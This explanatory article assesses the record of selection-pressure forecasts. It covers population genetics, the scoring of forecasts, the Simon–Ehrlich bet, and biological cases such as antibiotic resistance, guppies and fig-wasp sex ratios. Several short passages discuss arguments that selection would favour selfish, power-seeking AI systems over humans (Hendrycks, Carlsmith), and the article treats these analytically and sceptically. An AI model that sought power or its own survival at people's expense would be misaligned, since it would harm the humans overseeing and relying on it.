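# The track record of selection-pressure arguments in predicting real outcomes

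## What a selection-pressure argument claims

A selection-pressure argument is a forecast or explanation of which variants become common, based on competition between them. The variants differ in a trait that affects how many copies or descendants each leaves. The resulting difference in success is the selection pressure. Biologists reason this way about plants and animals, and others have applied the reasoning to famine, human motives, the efficiency of firms and the goals of artificial intelligence.

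Pest controllers kill German cockroaches with insecticide mixed into sweet bait, but in a number of populations the bait stopped working because the insects would no longer eat glucose. Jensen, Wada-Katsumata and colleagues (2017) explain in *Persistence of a sugar-rejecting cockroach genotype under various dietary regimes* that glucose sets off the nerve cells that respond to bitter tastes in these cockroaches, and that a single major gene controls the change. Cockroaches with the ordinary taste for sugar ate the bait and died, while those with the aversion survived and passed it on. This happened without anyone designing the aversion or any cockroach working out that sugar meant poison.

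### The three conditions

The usual statement of the conditions for selection comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. *The Units of Selection* (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to three principles: individuals differ, the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates, and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations. Biologists call these variation, differential fitness and heredity. The heredity condition, as originally worded, is slightly too strict. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith gives a counterexample. If tall parents have more children than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height no longer affects anyone's success. It is enough for the trait to be heritable, even if fitness is not, and Lewontin's own later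 versions require only that.

The general form of the argument is then short:

1. Variants differ in some trait.
2. Offspring or copies tend to resemble what they came from.
3. One variant leaves more copies than the others because of the trait.
4. Therefore that variant will prevail.

These conditions can be met without genes. As Lewontin pointed out, the correlation between parent and offspring could just as well be cultural. Scarcity isn't required either. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can eat are still under selection if one divides faster. The conditions can also hold for genes, individuals or whole populations, and there is a long dispute over which of these units drives the change (the level of selection).

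The conditions can also hold far outside biology, as they do for chain letters. *Chain Letters & Evolutionary Histories* (Bennett, Li and Ma, 2003) examines 33 versions of a letter that promised luck to people who passed it on and threatened those who did not. People photocopied the letter until it became hard to read, then somebody retyped it and introduced new errors. Names and sums of money changed freely ("Carlo Dadditt" turned up in many spellings), while the parts that got the letter passed on hardly changed. The researchers used the pattern of errors to draw a family tree of the letters, much as a biologist would for mammals.

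Some theorists think Lewontin's recipe is too narrow. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) treats it as a special case of a broader process that needs neither reproduction nor a population. *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution* (Thomas, Capp and colleagues, 2026) describes tumours and microbial communities in which some arrangements last longer than others. It presents this as a complement to Darwinian selection, not as a rival cause. Most selection-pressure arguments about the future involve copying, so Lewontin's recipe remains the natural place to start.

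LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection*, a chapter of an open textbook, defines the fitness of a type as the number of offspring an individual of that type can expect to have. Only the ratio between types' fitnesses affects which one spreads, so fitness always means success relative to rivals. A type can therefore take over a population that is dying out, provided its rivals are dying out faster. Fitness does not measure health, merit or intent, though readers may assume it does.

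### From survivors to the next generation

Suppose a drought kills small-beaked birds, so that the survivors' beaks are on average 2 mm deeper than those of the whole population before the drought. Their chicks will probably not be 2 mm above the old average. Part of the survivors' advantage came from diet or luck in growing up, and chicks do not inherit that part. How much carries over depends on heritability, written h², which is the share of the variation in a trait, in a given population and environment, that is due to inherited differences. The breeder's equation puts the two together:

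R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the trait's average among individuals that reproduce minus its average before selection. R, the response, is the change in the average from one generation to the next. With a heritability of 0.3 and a selection differential of 2 mm, the response is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 mm. If heritability is zero, the response is zero regardless of the selection differential.

Breeders can also use the equation to estimate heritability from an observed response. LibreTexts' *The Response to Phenotypic Selection* gives the example of maize that breeders in Illinois selected for oil. In 1897 the average oil content was 4.78%, the plants chosen as parents averaged 5.2%, and their offspring averaged 5.1%. The parents were 0.42 points above the original mean and the offspring 0.32, so the heritability was about 0.76. If heritability and selection both stay constant, the trait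 changes linearly, by n times h²S after n generations. The high-oil line came close to this, rising from 4.7% in 1896 to 22.1% in 2004, but the breeders chose its parents every season. In the low-oil line, the response flattened out as the oil content neared zero.

A more general formula, which the population geneticist George Price derived, covers every change in an average and not just the inherited response to selection. In words, the change in the average of a trait equals the part that comes from some parents leaving more offspring than others, plus the part that comes from offspring differing from their parents. In symbols:

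Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is a parent's value of the trait and z̄ is the population average. The parent's fitness, w, is scaled so that the average is 1, and Δz is the average value among its offspring minus its own value. The first term, the covariance Cov(w, z), is selection. It is positive when parents with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term, E(wΔz), is the average of Δz weighted by each parent's number of offspring. Biologists call it transmission, and it includes everything else that changes the trait between generations, such as copying error, a changed environment or a bias in how the trait passes on.

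A small example shows why the second term matters. Suppose half the parents measure 10 mm and half 12 mm, and the larger ones leave three times as many offspring, so fitness is 0.5 for the smaller parents and 1.5 for the larger. The covariance is then 0.5 mm, and selection alone would raise the average from 11 mm to 11.5 mm. But if every parent's offspring are 0.5 mm smaller than the parent, the transmission term is −0.5 mm and the average stays at 11 mm. Godfrey-Smith discusses a fuller example of this kind, from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which a population of twelve has variation, clear differences in fitness and a heritability of 0.74, yet the next generation has the same make-up as the last.

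The Price equation is easy to overrate as a forecasting tool. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that it is a mathematical identity, which follows from the definitions of its terms and would hold whatever happened. Critics have compared it to a footballer who, when asked how the team will win, answers that it will score more goals than the opposition. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to be told this, and that the equation likewise defines selection. That seems right, but the definition does not help with forecasting. Predicting with the equation requires values for both terms in a generation that does not exist yet, and those have to come from measurement or from a model of the particular case.

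### How fast a variant spreads

Even where selection does push a variant upward, the time it takes depends heavily on the size of the advantage. In the simplest model, each generation multiplies the ratio of the favoured type to its rival by the ratio of their fitnesses. A variant at 1% of the population stands at 1 to 99. To reach 50%, or 1 to 1, that ratio has to grow 99-fold. The number of generations is therefore

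t = ln 99 / ln(fitness ratio)

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 5% advantage this is 4.595 / 0.0488, or about 94 generations. For a 1% advantage it is 4.595 / 0.00995, or about 460. Going on from 50% to 99% takes as long again, which agrees with the figure of 924 generations for the whole journey at a 1% advantage in the University of British Columbia's *One-Locus Selection Models*, a set of lecture notes.

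| Advantage per generation | Generations from 1% to 50% | If a generation lasts one day | If a generation lasts 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 460 | 15 months | 11,500 years |
| 5% | about 94 | 3 months | 2,350 years |
| 50% | about 11 | 11 days | 280 years |

Viruses are among the fastest to respond to selection. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with an HIV-like virus whose generations last about a day. Researchers began treating the animal with an antiviral drug twelve weeks after infection. A resistance mutation was still undetectable in week 13, but by week 20 every virus carried it.

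The calculations assume that the advantage never changes, that no new variants arrive by mutation or migration, and that the population is large enough for chance not to matter. A forecaster also needs a number for the size of the advantage. Matthen and Ariew (2002) observe that fitness in the everyday sense only ranks one type above another, which isn't enough to calculate the size of a change. Many selection-pressure arguments outside biology provide only a ranking, so they can't be used to predict whether the takeover will take a decade or ten thousand years.

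### Three claims of different strength

People who make selection-pressure arguments often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that selection acts on some trait, meaning that the trait meets Lewontin's conditions. A stronger claim is that selection will move the trait in a stated direction. The strongest is that the trait will reach a stated endpoint by a stated time.

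Selection can act on a trait without changing its average. If medium-sized birds do best and both extremes do badly, birds differ in fitness and size may be highly heritable, but the average size stays the same because neither larger nor smaller birds have an advantage. Godfrey-Smith uses cases like this to show that the three conditions do not reliably produce change. To predict the direction of change, one has to know how fitness varies across the trait's whole range, and that transmission is not working against selection.

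The gap between a direction and an end point is clearest in a study of finches on the Galápagos island of Daphne Major, where the biologists Peter and Rosemary Grant measured two species for three decades. *Unpredictable Evolution in a 30-Year Study of Darwin's Finches* (2002) reports that the change in beaks from one generation to the next was close to heritability times selection differential, with a correlation of 0.83 between predicted and observed values over ten comparisons. Yet the Grants conclude that nobody could have predicted at the start what the birds would look like at the end. In the medium ground finch, selection on size reversed direction as the food supply changed. In the cactus finch, selection repeatedly favoured large bodies and never favoured small beaks, but the birds became smaller and blunter-beaked. The Grants attribute this mainly to occasional interbreeding with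 the other species. Someone who knew which way selection was pushing the cactus finch would therefore still have been wrong about how it would change.

### What selection favours

Selection favours whatever leaves more copies in the actual environment. Glucose aversion, for example, saved cockroaches in baited kitchens but was a handicap where there was no poison. Jensen and colleagues set up 48 caged populations with equal numbers of glucose-averse and ordinary cockroaches and gave them no poison. If the two types had been equally fit, a quarter of the insects would later have been of the pure ordinary type. After a year, the share was significantly above a quarter on all four diets, including those with almost no glucose.

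"The fittest will survive" does not by itself predict aggression, efficiency or progress. Selection favours aggression where fighting wins mates or food without doing the fighter too much harm. Where a farmer decides which animals breed, aggressive animals may be the first to be removed. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this point about domesticated animals in *The Selfish Machine?* and add that many early predictions about evolving machines relied on an outdated picture of natural selection as a drive towards perfection. Selection need not produce the most efficient form either, because a population under steady selection moves to the nearest peak of fitness and stays there, even if reaching a much higher peak would only require passing through less fit forms, as LibreTexts explains. Nor does progress necessarily follow, since outcompeting rivals need not leave anyone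 better off. For example, cancer cells outbreed neighbouring cells and can kill the body they live in.

### Behaviour and goals

Arguments about selection often end in a claim about selfishness, which can refer to behaviour or to goals. Self-serving behaviour increases an entity's own survival, copying or power at others' expense, whatever causes it. A self-serving goal is an aim, held by the entity itself, to survive, spread or gain power. Chain letters show the behaviour without the goal, since a sheet of paper has no aims. They frightened people into spending time and postage on sending out copies, and *Chain Letter Evolution* (VanArsdale, 1998) estimates that billions of luck letters circulated over a century.

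Selection acts on effects, so evidence of selection is primarily evidence about behaviour. Hendrycks (2023), who applies Lewontin's conditions to AI in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, accepts this and uses "selfish" to describe behaviour without implying conscious intent. Boudry and Friederich go further. They argue that even the genes of domesticated animals can be called selfish replicators, in the technical sense that some spread at the expense of others, but that this gives no grounds for expecting the animals to be selfish or domineering.

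The distinction matters for prediction because goals and habits can lead to different behavior when circumstances change. An animal that aimed at its own survival, and understood its situation, would start eating glucose once the poison was gone. But glucose-averse cockroaches refuse high concentrations of it even after two days without food, and Jensen and colleagues found that more of their young died when glucose-rich food was their only food. Selection had given them a reflex that used to keep them alive. An argument that some process will produce a system with the goal of surviving, which would look for new ways to survive when the old ones fail, therefore needs a further premise about what goes on inside the system.

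## How to score a past prediction and use the score

How far to trust a selection-pressure argument depends partly on how earlier ones turned out. Checking this is harder than it sounds, because old forecasts are often vague and the people scoring them may know which side they would like to win. A fixed procedure helps:

1. Write the claim down with a trait, a direction, a size and a date.
2. Check that the forecaster made it before anyone knew the outcome.
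3. Name the best rival theory and write down what it predicted.
4. Choose the measure and the time window before looking at the results.
5. Mark the claim a hit, a partial hit, a miss or untestable.

### Writing the claim and marking it

Many forecasts are too vague to score. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, gives the example of a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, which has dates but no standard of reliability. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow by 55%, from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000, is easy to check. The real figure for 2000 was a little over 6.1 billion, about 3% below the forecast. That is a hit if the scorer allows an error of 5% but not if the limit is 2%, so the scorer needs to settle the margin in advance. A precise forecast can still be wrong. In 1960 the physicist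 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues forecast that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026 (DeGeurin, 2026, *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*), but there are about 8.3 billion people and growth has slowed.

A prediction is a hit if it gets the direction, size and date right. It is a partial hit if it gets the direction right but the size or date wrong, and a miss if it gets the direction wrong or forecasts a change that never comes. It is untestable if it lacks a date or a measure, or if the data needed to check it are missing. The tally should list untestable predictions separately, because a forecaster with two checkable claims and fifty vague ones has little track record.

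People can still disagree about a score. The science fiction writer Robert Heinlein said in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and people reached orbit in 1961. Yet *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky, 2022) marked the forecast incorrect, and a reader objected. The mark makes sense only if "space travel" meant more than a few astronauts reaching space.

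The share of predictions that came true also means little unless we know how confident the forecaster was. Someone who was right half the time was overconfident if they claimed to be 90% sure, but not if they claimed 50%. Muehlhauser found that long-range forecasters often gave no indication of their confidence, or used words such as "likely", which readers take to mean very different probabilities.

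### Prediction and accommodation

An explanation fitted to a known outcome is called an accommodation. Selection makes accommodations easy to produce, because once a trait is common, somebody can nearly always think of an advantage it might have given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes a thought experiment by Patrick Maher that shows why timing matters. One person watches 99 coin tosses, recites the results and predicts that the 100th toss will be heads. Another writes down the same 100 results before the first toss, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both predict heads for the last toss, but the second person's prediction is far more believable. The chance of guessing 99 tosses by luck is (1/2)⁹⁹, or about 1 in 6 × 10²⁹, so the second person very probably has a reliable method.

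Whether a theory came before or after the evidence matters to a scorer, who rarely knows how somebody arrived at the theory. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought the timing adds nothing to the support a theory gets from the evidence and the reasons the theorist had beforehand. That may be right in principle, but people can fudge a theory to fit evidence they already have. Chemists once thought that burning substances gave off a material called phlogiston. When they learned that some substances gained weight on burning, defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. Researchers can also find a pattern by searching for long enough. The encyclopedia describes a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with later traits such as nail biting. It found several high correlations, but with so many comparisons some were likely to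 appear by chance.

An accommodation, an explanation made after the outcome is known, can still be true. The explanation for the sugar-averse cockroaches came after the bait had failed, but it also draws on evidence that Jensen and colleagues reported from the insects' nerve cells and genes. It supports the theory of selection but doesn't count toward anyone's forecasting record.

A correct prediction is also weak evidence for a theory if a rival theory predicted the same result. In the earlier example, a drought kills small-beaked birds. Suppose a rival theory holds that the survivors' beaks are deep only because those birds ate well when young. Both theories predict deep beaks among the survivors, so only measurements of their chicks can distinguish the theories. The chicks' beaks should be deeper than the old average if beak depth is heritable, and should return to that average if diet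 explains everything.

If there is no serious rival, the scorer can compare the forecast with a continuation of the past trend, or with chance. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who ran long forecasting studies with political experts, gave them questions with a fixed set of answers. As Muehlhauser explains, Tetlock therefore knew that a random guesser would correctly answer half the questions with two possible answers and a third of those with three.

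### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The choice of measure and window can decide a result by itself, as happened with a famous bet about scarcity. The economist Julian Simon thought that human ingenuity would keep raw materials cheap. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, known for forecasting famine, thought population growth would make them scarce and expensive. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) sets out the terms. In 1980 Ehrlich chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and the two men staked $200 on each metal's price, adjusted for inflation, ten years later. By 1990 all five were cheaper. The real price of the basket had fallen by 36%, according to Pooley and Tupy (2020), in *Luck or insight?*, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. (That is more than 36% of $1,000, probably because the payment was in 1990 dollars and consumer prices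 had risen by nearly 60%.)

Some commentators took the result as proof that scarcity was not a serious problem. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or skill?*, replayed the bet for every ten-year window between 1900 and 2008 and found that Ehrlich would have won 61.6% of them. Pooley and Tupy extended the replay to 2019 and found that Simon would have won 69.9%. Both teams used US Geological Survey prices for the same five metals.

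| Analysis | Price measure | Ten-year windows | Simon wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | Adjusted for consumer prices | 99, to 2008 | 38.4% |
| Pooley and Tupy, all years | Hours of blue-collar pay | 110, to 2019 | 54.2% |
| Pooley and Tupy, without war years | Hours of blue-collar pay | 73, to 2019 | 69.9% |

Kiel and colleagues adjusted for general inflation, as the bet did. Pooley and Tupy instead divided each price by hourly pay to get the working time needed to buy the metal. Wages rose much faster than consumer prices over the century, so a metal whose price only kept up with inflation took fewer hours of work to buy. This measure, together with eleven more years of data, raised Simon's share from 38.4% to 54.2%.

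The rest of the difference comes from a clause in the contract that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war on 24 September 1990. Pooley and Tupy therefore dropped 37 windows, and their totals imply that Ehrlich would have won about 28 of them.

Both choices have some basis, since hours of work are a sensible measure of what people can afford and the war clause was part of the deal. But pay can rise for reasons unrelated to how much copper is left. The United States has not formally declared war since the Second World War, so Pooley and Tupy had to decide, decades later, that Korea, Vietnam and the War on Terror counted. Counting the War on Terror removes the window from 1998 to 2008, which was Ehrlich's best in the other analysis. Kiel and colleagues' figure is a better guide to who would usually have won on the agreed measure, though they ignored the war clause.

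Even the 61.6% figure is less reliable than it looks, because neighbouring windows share nine of their ten years. The 99 windows therefore contain roughly as much independent information as ten separate decades. A single window can also change the average considerably. Kiel and colleagues' working paper (2009) stopped at 2007, and adding the window ending in 2008 raised Ehrlich's average return from 10.5% to 12.8%.

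The choice of commodities also matters. *Better lucky than good* (Emmett and Grabowski, 2022) treats the bet as an investment and concludes that Ehrlich should win more often than not with a carefully chosen portfolio. But *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* (Kirchner, 2025) finds that Simon would also have won the original decade with an index of 42 commodities.

Our World in Data argues that a ten-year bet was a poor test of Simon's and Ehrlich's views, because both were about the long run. Prices over a decade depend on recessions, cartels, speculation and politics as well as scarcity. Over more than a century, the real prices of the five metals rose and fell around a fairly steady level, even though the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. This longer record is better evidence against Ehrlich's expectation of steep price rises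 than the result of the bet.

In Malthusian reasoning, population outgrows resources, scarcity follows, and people then compete for what is left. Ehrlich's bet tested only the prediction of scarcity. It did not compare variants that left different numbers of descendants, so it did not test selection. It counts as a miss for Ehrlich on metal prices, but not as evidence either way about what competition does to a population.

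### Which forecasts people remember

People remember spectacular failures much better than routine successes. In December 2026, Demsas was still objecting to a eulogy that called Ehrlich a visionary, in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything* (2026). Far fewer people remember that the climate scientist James Hansen won a $100 bet within months of Simon's victory, when 1990 turned out to be the hottest year on record by three measures. Donella Meadows tells both stories and quotes the loser, Hugh Ellsaesser, as saying that Hansen "lucked out". Similarly, biologists know well that the Grants' predictions about finch beaks closely matched what they observed, but hardly anybody else does.

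Muehlhauser notes that writers who believe in long-range forecasting tend to list forecasts that came true, while sceptics list the embarrassing ones. Choosing the sample without looking at the results avoids this bias. Karnofsky did something like this with Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for their fiction rather than for accurate predictions. Researchers collected predictions from about a third of their non-fiction and rated each for difficulty, from 1 for something already generally known to 5 for something with no trend to go on. Asimov and Clarke got about half right and Heinlein about 35%, though Karnofsky found Asimov's correct predictions more impressive than Clarke's.

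Karnofsky called this record "fine" but admitted that there was no clear benchmark for saying so. Dan Luu reviewed futurists' predictions in detail and judged the overall record to be quite bad. *Long range subjective probability* uses a cleaner design, because nobody could have chosen its questions based on how they turned out. It scores experts' answers to questions Tetlock asked in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and nuclear weapons, the last of which could be settled in 2022.

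There is no representative sample of selection-pressure arguments. People still discuss certain cases because they were influential, notorious or easy to measure, so a hit rate calculated from those cases is only a rough guide.

### Choosing a reference class

To apply a record to a new case, a forecaster needs a reference class, the set of past cases that shows how often something similar has happened. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) describes the method, which comes from the work of the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. The forecaster finds similar past projects, works out the distribution of their results and places the new project within it. This usually means moving the first guess towards the average and widening the range around it.

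The method works well when the past cases are very similar. *Inside Outside View* gives the example of Japanese students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about earlier essays, the students said they had usually finished one day before the deadline, which was a much better guide than their plans.

It is less clear how to forecast something new. The economist Robin Hanson argues that forecasts about the distant future should start from a class of similar cases rather than an attempt to picture the outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, replies that this turns into "reference class tennis", in which each side finds a different class obvious. One side might compare the internet to the invention of agriculture, and the other to television. A person forecasting the behaviour of AI systems could likewise choose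 wild animals, farm animals or commercial products, and would get a different answer from each. *Multitudinous outside views* argues that somebody has to decide what counts as similar before there can be a base rate, so the method always requires some judgement.

The best response is probably to use several reference classes and say what each has in common with the new case. Shared causes matter more than shared appearance. For example, if people decide which AI systems to copy, that is a reason to look at farm animals, because people also decide which of those to breed. Small classes leave a lot of uncertainty. Three correct predictions out of ten suggest a success rate of 30%, but even with a fair sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

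### Estimates with several steps

Many forecasts depend on several things being true at once. If there are five steps, each with a probability of 0.8, and they are independent, the probability that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or 0.33. The steps are often not independent, though, and the general rule is

P(A, B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and so on for longer chains. Suppose that each of the five steps still has a probability of 0.8 on its own, but that each later step has a probability of 0.95 once all the earlier ones have held. The result is then 0.8 × 0.95⁴, or 0.65. If the steps always stand or fall together, it is 0.8. Steps can also work against each other, and if exactly one of the five always fails, the probability that all hold is zero. Knowing only that each step has a probability of 0.8 therefore leaves everything from 0 to 0.8 open.

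The outcome may also happen even if the chain fails. If the independent chain fails with a probability of 0.67, and the outcome still happens in a fifth of those cases, its total probability is 0.33 + 0.67 × 0.2, or about 0.46. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) therefore treats estimates from a chain of premises about AI catastrophe as lower bounds.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky objects to the whole method, arguing that almost any claim looks unlikely once it is split into enough stages. People are reluctant to give probabilities close to 1, and even twenty stages at 0.9 each multiply to only 0.12. His main example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in August 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. After Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures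 gave him a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets gave him 74%. Yudkowsky suspects that Silver judged the later stages without imagining how strong a candidate would have to be to reach them.

The warning is useful, but giving up the method seems excessive. One surprising nomination does not show that such estimates are usually too low, and a commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in one of Tetlock's tournaments used the method all the time. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which listing enough alternative routes can make almost anything look likely. Ten routes at 10% each make an outcome certain if no two can happen together, but only 65% likely if they are independent. Guessing slightly too high for each route can also greatly inflate the total.

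A short chain is still a good way to find out which step two people disagree about.

### The six questions

The six questions below cover the points where a selection-pressure argument can fail. Their answers overlap, so multiplying six probabilities would repeat the mistake of treating related steps as independent.

1. Is the trait inherited and the selection measured? Without values for both, the breeder's equation gives neither a size nor a date.
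2. Will people change the conditions? A selection pressure lasts only as long as the environment that produces it, and people who see a bad outcome coming may act to prevent it.
3. What unit is selected? A trait can help a group while harming the individuals that have it, so the forecast may depend on the level of selection.
4. Does fitness fix the motive? Different motives can lead to the same successful behaviour, and so can a reflex with no motive behind it.
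5. Do the losers disappear in time? If less successful variants survive for decades, the takeover may come long after the forecast's date.
6. Does competition reward the harm? A harmful trait spreads through competition only if the harm, or something that comes with it, gives an advantage.

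## Is the trait inherited and the selection measured? Cases from biology

Selection-pressure arguments have their best chance of success in biology, because biologists can breed the organisms they study and count the offspring. Several forecasts there came true, and one came close to the right numbers. Others failed even though the trait was heritable and selection was clearly acting on it.

### Resistance to drugs and insecticides

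In his Nobel lecture, *Penicillin* (1945), Alexander Fleming warned that the drug might stop working. He imagined a Mr. X who buys penicillin for a sore throat and takes too little, "not enough to kill the streptococci but enough to educate them". Mrs. X then catches the resistant bacteria, develops pneumonia and dies because penicillin no longer works. "Educate" is misleading, since the drug mostly kills the susceptible bacteria and leaves the resistant ones to multiply, but Fleming's forecast doesn't depend on that word.

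Fleming already had evidence of resistance. Weak doses readily produced resistant microbes in the laboratory, and this had occasionally happened in patients. *An enzyme from bacteria able to destroy penicillin* (1940) had described one of the mechanisms. At 106, the allergist Bill Frankland told Imperial College London that Fleming had predicted resistance in a 1936 lecture. That would make the forecast more impressive, but a memory some eighty years old is weak evidence for a date.

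*Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi, Vollset and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 4.71 million deaths in 2021 involved a resistant infection. That figure includes 1.14 million deaths caused by resistance, meaning they would not have happened if drugs had still worked against the same infections. The Straits Times' *Drug-resistant infections putting modern medicine at risk, WHO warns* (2026) mistakenly describes the 4.7 million as additional to the smaller figure. The true toll may be higher, because a study that followed 10,000 patients in 19 countries found that resistance accounted for far more of the deaths from severe hospital infections than models had estimated (Gavi, *Drug resistance could be behind twice as many Asian hospital deaths*).

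Fleming predicted the direction correctly but gave no size or date to test. In 2014 a British government review projected 10 million deaths a year from drug resistance by 2050, including deaths from resistant malaria and HIV. Naghavi and colleagues now expect bacterial resistance to cause 1.91 million deaths in 2050. Resistance is much easier to predict than the number of deaths, which also depends on vaccines, sanitation and hospital care. Between 1990 and 2021, deaths from bacterial resistance fell by more than half among children under five and rose by more than 80% among people aged 70 and over.

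Using fewer antibiotics would weaken the selection pressure, but perhaps only slightly. *Burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance associated with modifiable human antibiotic consumption* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) compares resistance and drug use in 114 countries. It estimates that 10% less antibiotic use would be associated with 38,000 fewer deaths a year, about 3% of the deaths that resistance causes.

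Entomologists expected the same problem with Bt crops, which carry a gene from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* for a protein that kills certain insects. Their main defence was the refuge, an area of ordinary plants near the Bt crop. *Governing evolution* explains why it should work when resistance is recessive, meaning that an insect needs two copies of the resistance gene to survive. If one copy of the gene in a thousand is resistant, only about one insect in a million has two resistant copies (0.001 × 0.001). Without a refuge, the few survivors mate with each other and all their offspring are resistant. With a refuge, a survivor will almost certainly mate with one of the many susceptible insects, and their offspring will carry one resistant copy and die on the crop.

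Resistance did evolve, and the number of cases serious enough to affect pest control rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 by 2020, according to *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* reports these cases in 11 pest species and seven countries. The best evidence for refuges comes from one pest, the pink bollworm. It stayed susceptible in Arizona, where farmers planted refuges, and became resistant in India, where few did. Arizona and India differ in other ways too, but the entomologists had predicted this difference in resistance from the genetics before either outcome was known.

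### Guppies moved to safer streams

In 1976 the biologist John Endler moved 200 guppies from a stretch of river in Trinidad to a tributary that had no guppies. Large predatory fish called pike cichlids ate adult guppies in the river, but the tributary had only a small killifish, which sometimes ate young ones. In theory, where adults are likely to be eaten, selection favours guppies that mature early and have many young quickly. In the safer tributary, it should favour guppies that mature later and at a larger size and have fewer, bigger young.

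David Reznick, Heather Bryga and Endler reported in 1990 that the guppies had changed in the predicted direction after 11 years, or 30 to 60 generations. Guppies also grow larger if they eat better, so the researchers reared descendants of both populations in the laboratory under the same conditions for two generations. The differences remained, so they were inherited.

Later transplants usually gave the same result within a few generations, with some odd exceptions, according to *Do replicates of independent guppy lineages evolve similarly*. Traits that the theory covers less fully were harder to predict. *Experimental translocations to low predation lead to non-parallel increases* reports that relative brain size did not change in the same way in four streams stocked with guppies from the same river. Nobody has managed to run the experiment in reverse, because guppies moved from safe streams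 to dangerous ones have never established themselves (*Sex‐specific genetic differences in endurance swimming of Trinidadian guppies*).

The forecast was right about the direction, but part of the reasoning behind it was wrong. Reznick's team later marked wild guppies, tracked their survival, and found that guppies of every size, not just adults, died at higher rates in dangerous streams.

### Hamilton's sex ratio

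Most animals have about as many sons as daughters. If daughters were more common, each son would have more than one mate on average, so parents who had sons would have more grandchildren. In 1967 the biologist William Hamilton worked out what sex ratio to expect when males compete for mates only within a small group.

Suppose n female wasps lay equal numbers of eggs in the same patch. Their offspring mate there, and only the daughters then fly away. A mother with many sons gains little, because her sons mostly compete with each other. Let x be the fraction of her offspring that are male, and x* the fraction among the other mothers' offspring. Her success, W, is her daughters plus the females her sons mate with, per egg laid:

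W = (1 − x) + x × [(1 − x) + (n − 1)(1 − x*)] / [x + (n − 1)x*]

The long fraction is the number of females per male in the patch. At the stable sex ratio, no mother can do better by changing x slightly, so the slope of W must be zero when x = x*. This gives

−1 + (1 − x*)/x* − 1/(nx*) = 0

The −1 is the daughter she gives up for an extra son, and (1 − x*)/x* is the number of mates an average son gets. The last term is what her other sons lose, because they have one more rival and one fewer female to mate with. Solving for x* gives

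x* = (n − 1)/(2n)

The male fraction is 0.25 for two mothers and 0.45 for ten. For one mother it is zero, which in practice means just enough sons to mate with all her daughters.

The answer for two mothers is easy to check. If each lays 20 eggs and has 5 sons and 15 daughters, there are three females per male, so each mother's score is 15 daughters plus 5 × 3 mates for her sons, or 30. If one of them switches to 4 sons or to 6, her score drops to about 29.8.

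The wasps that pollinate figs are a good test, because they mate inside the fig where they hatched. *Interference Competition and High Temperatures Reduce the Virulence of Fig Wasps* gives typical observed values:

| Mothers in the fig | Predicted share of males | Observed share of males |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | just enough | about 10% |
| 2 | 25% | about 25% |
| 4 | 37.5% | about 40% |
| Many | approaches 50% | levels off near 50% |

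Wasp mothers lay most of their male eggs first. When the fig is crowded, each lays fewer eggs in total, so the share of sons rises without the mothers needing to calculate anything.

In wasps, unfertilised eggs become males and fertilised eggs become females. Inbreeding therefore makes mothers more closely related to their daughters but not to their sons, as *Pollinating fig wasps' simple solutions to complex sex ratio problems* explains. Hamilton later corrected his formula to account for this, which lowers the predicted share of sons for two mothers from 25% to 21%. The typical values are too rough to show which version is better.

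*Nasonia vitripennis*, a wasp that lays its eggs on fly pupae, also fits the assumptions well. Its males cannot fly, and its females usually mate once before leaving (*The quantitative genetic basis of sex ratio variation in Nasonia vitripennis*). In John Werren's experiments, published in 1980, females laying alone had roughly one son in ten offspring. A second female laying on the same pupa had a larger share of sons, especially if she added only a few eggs, as the theory predicted. Females short of sperm are an exception, and have too many sons because they cannot fertilise enough eggs (Holditch, Ochoa and colleagues, 2022, *Sperm Limitation Produces Male Biased Offspring Sex Ratios in the Wasp*).

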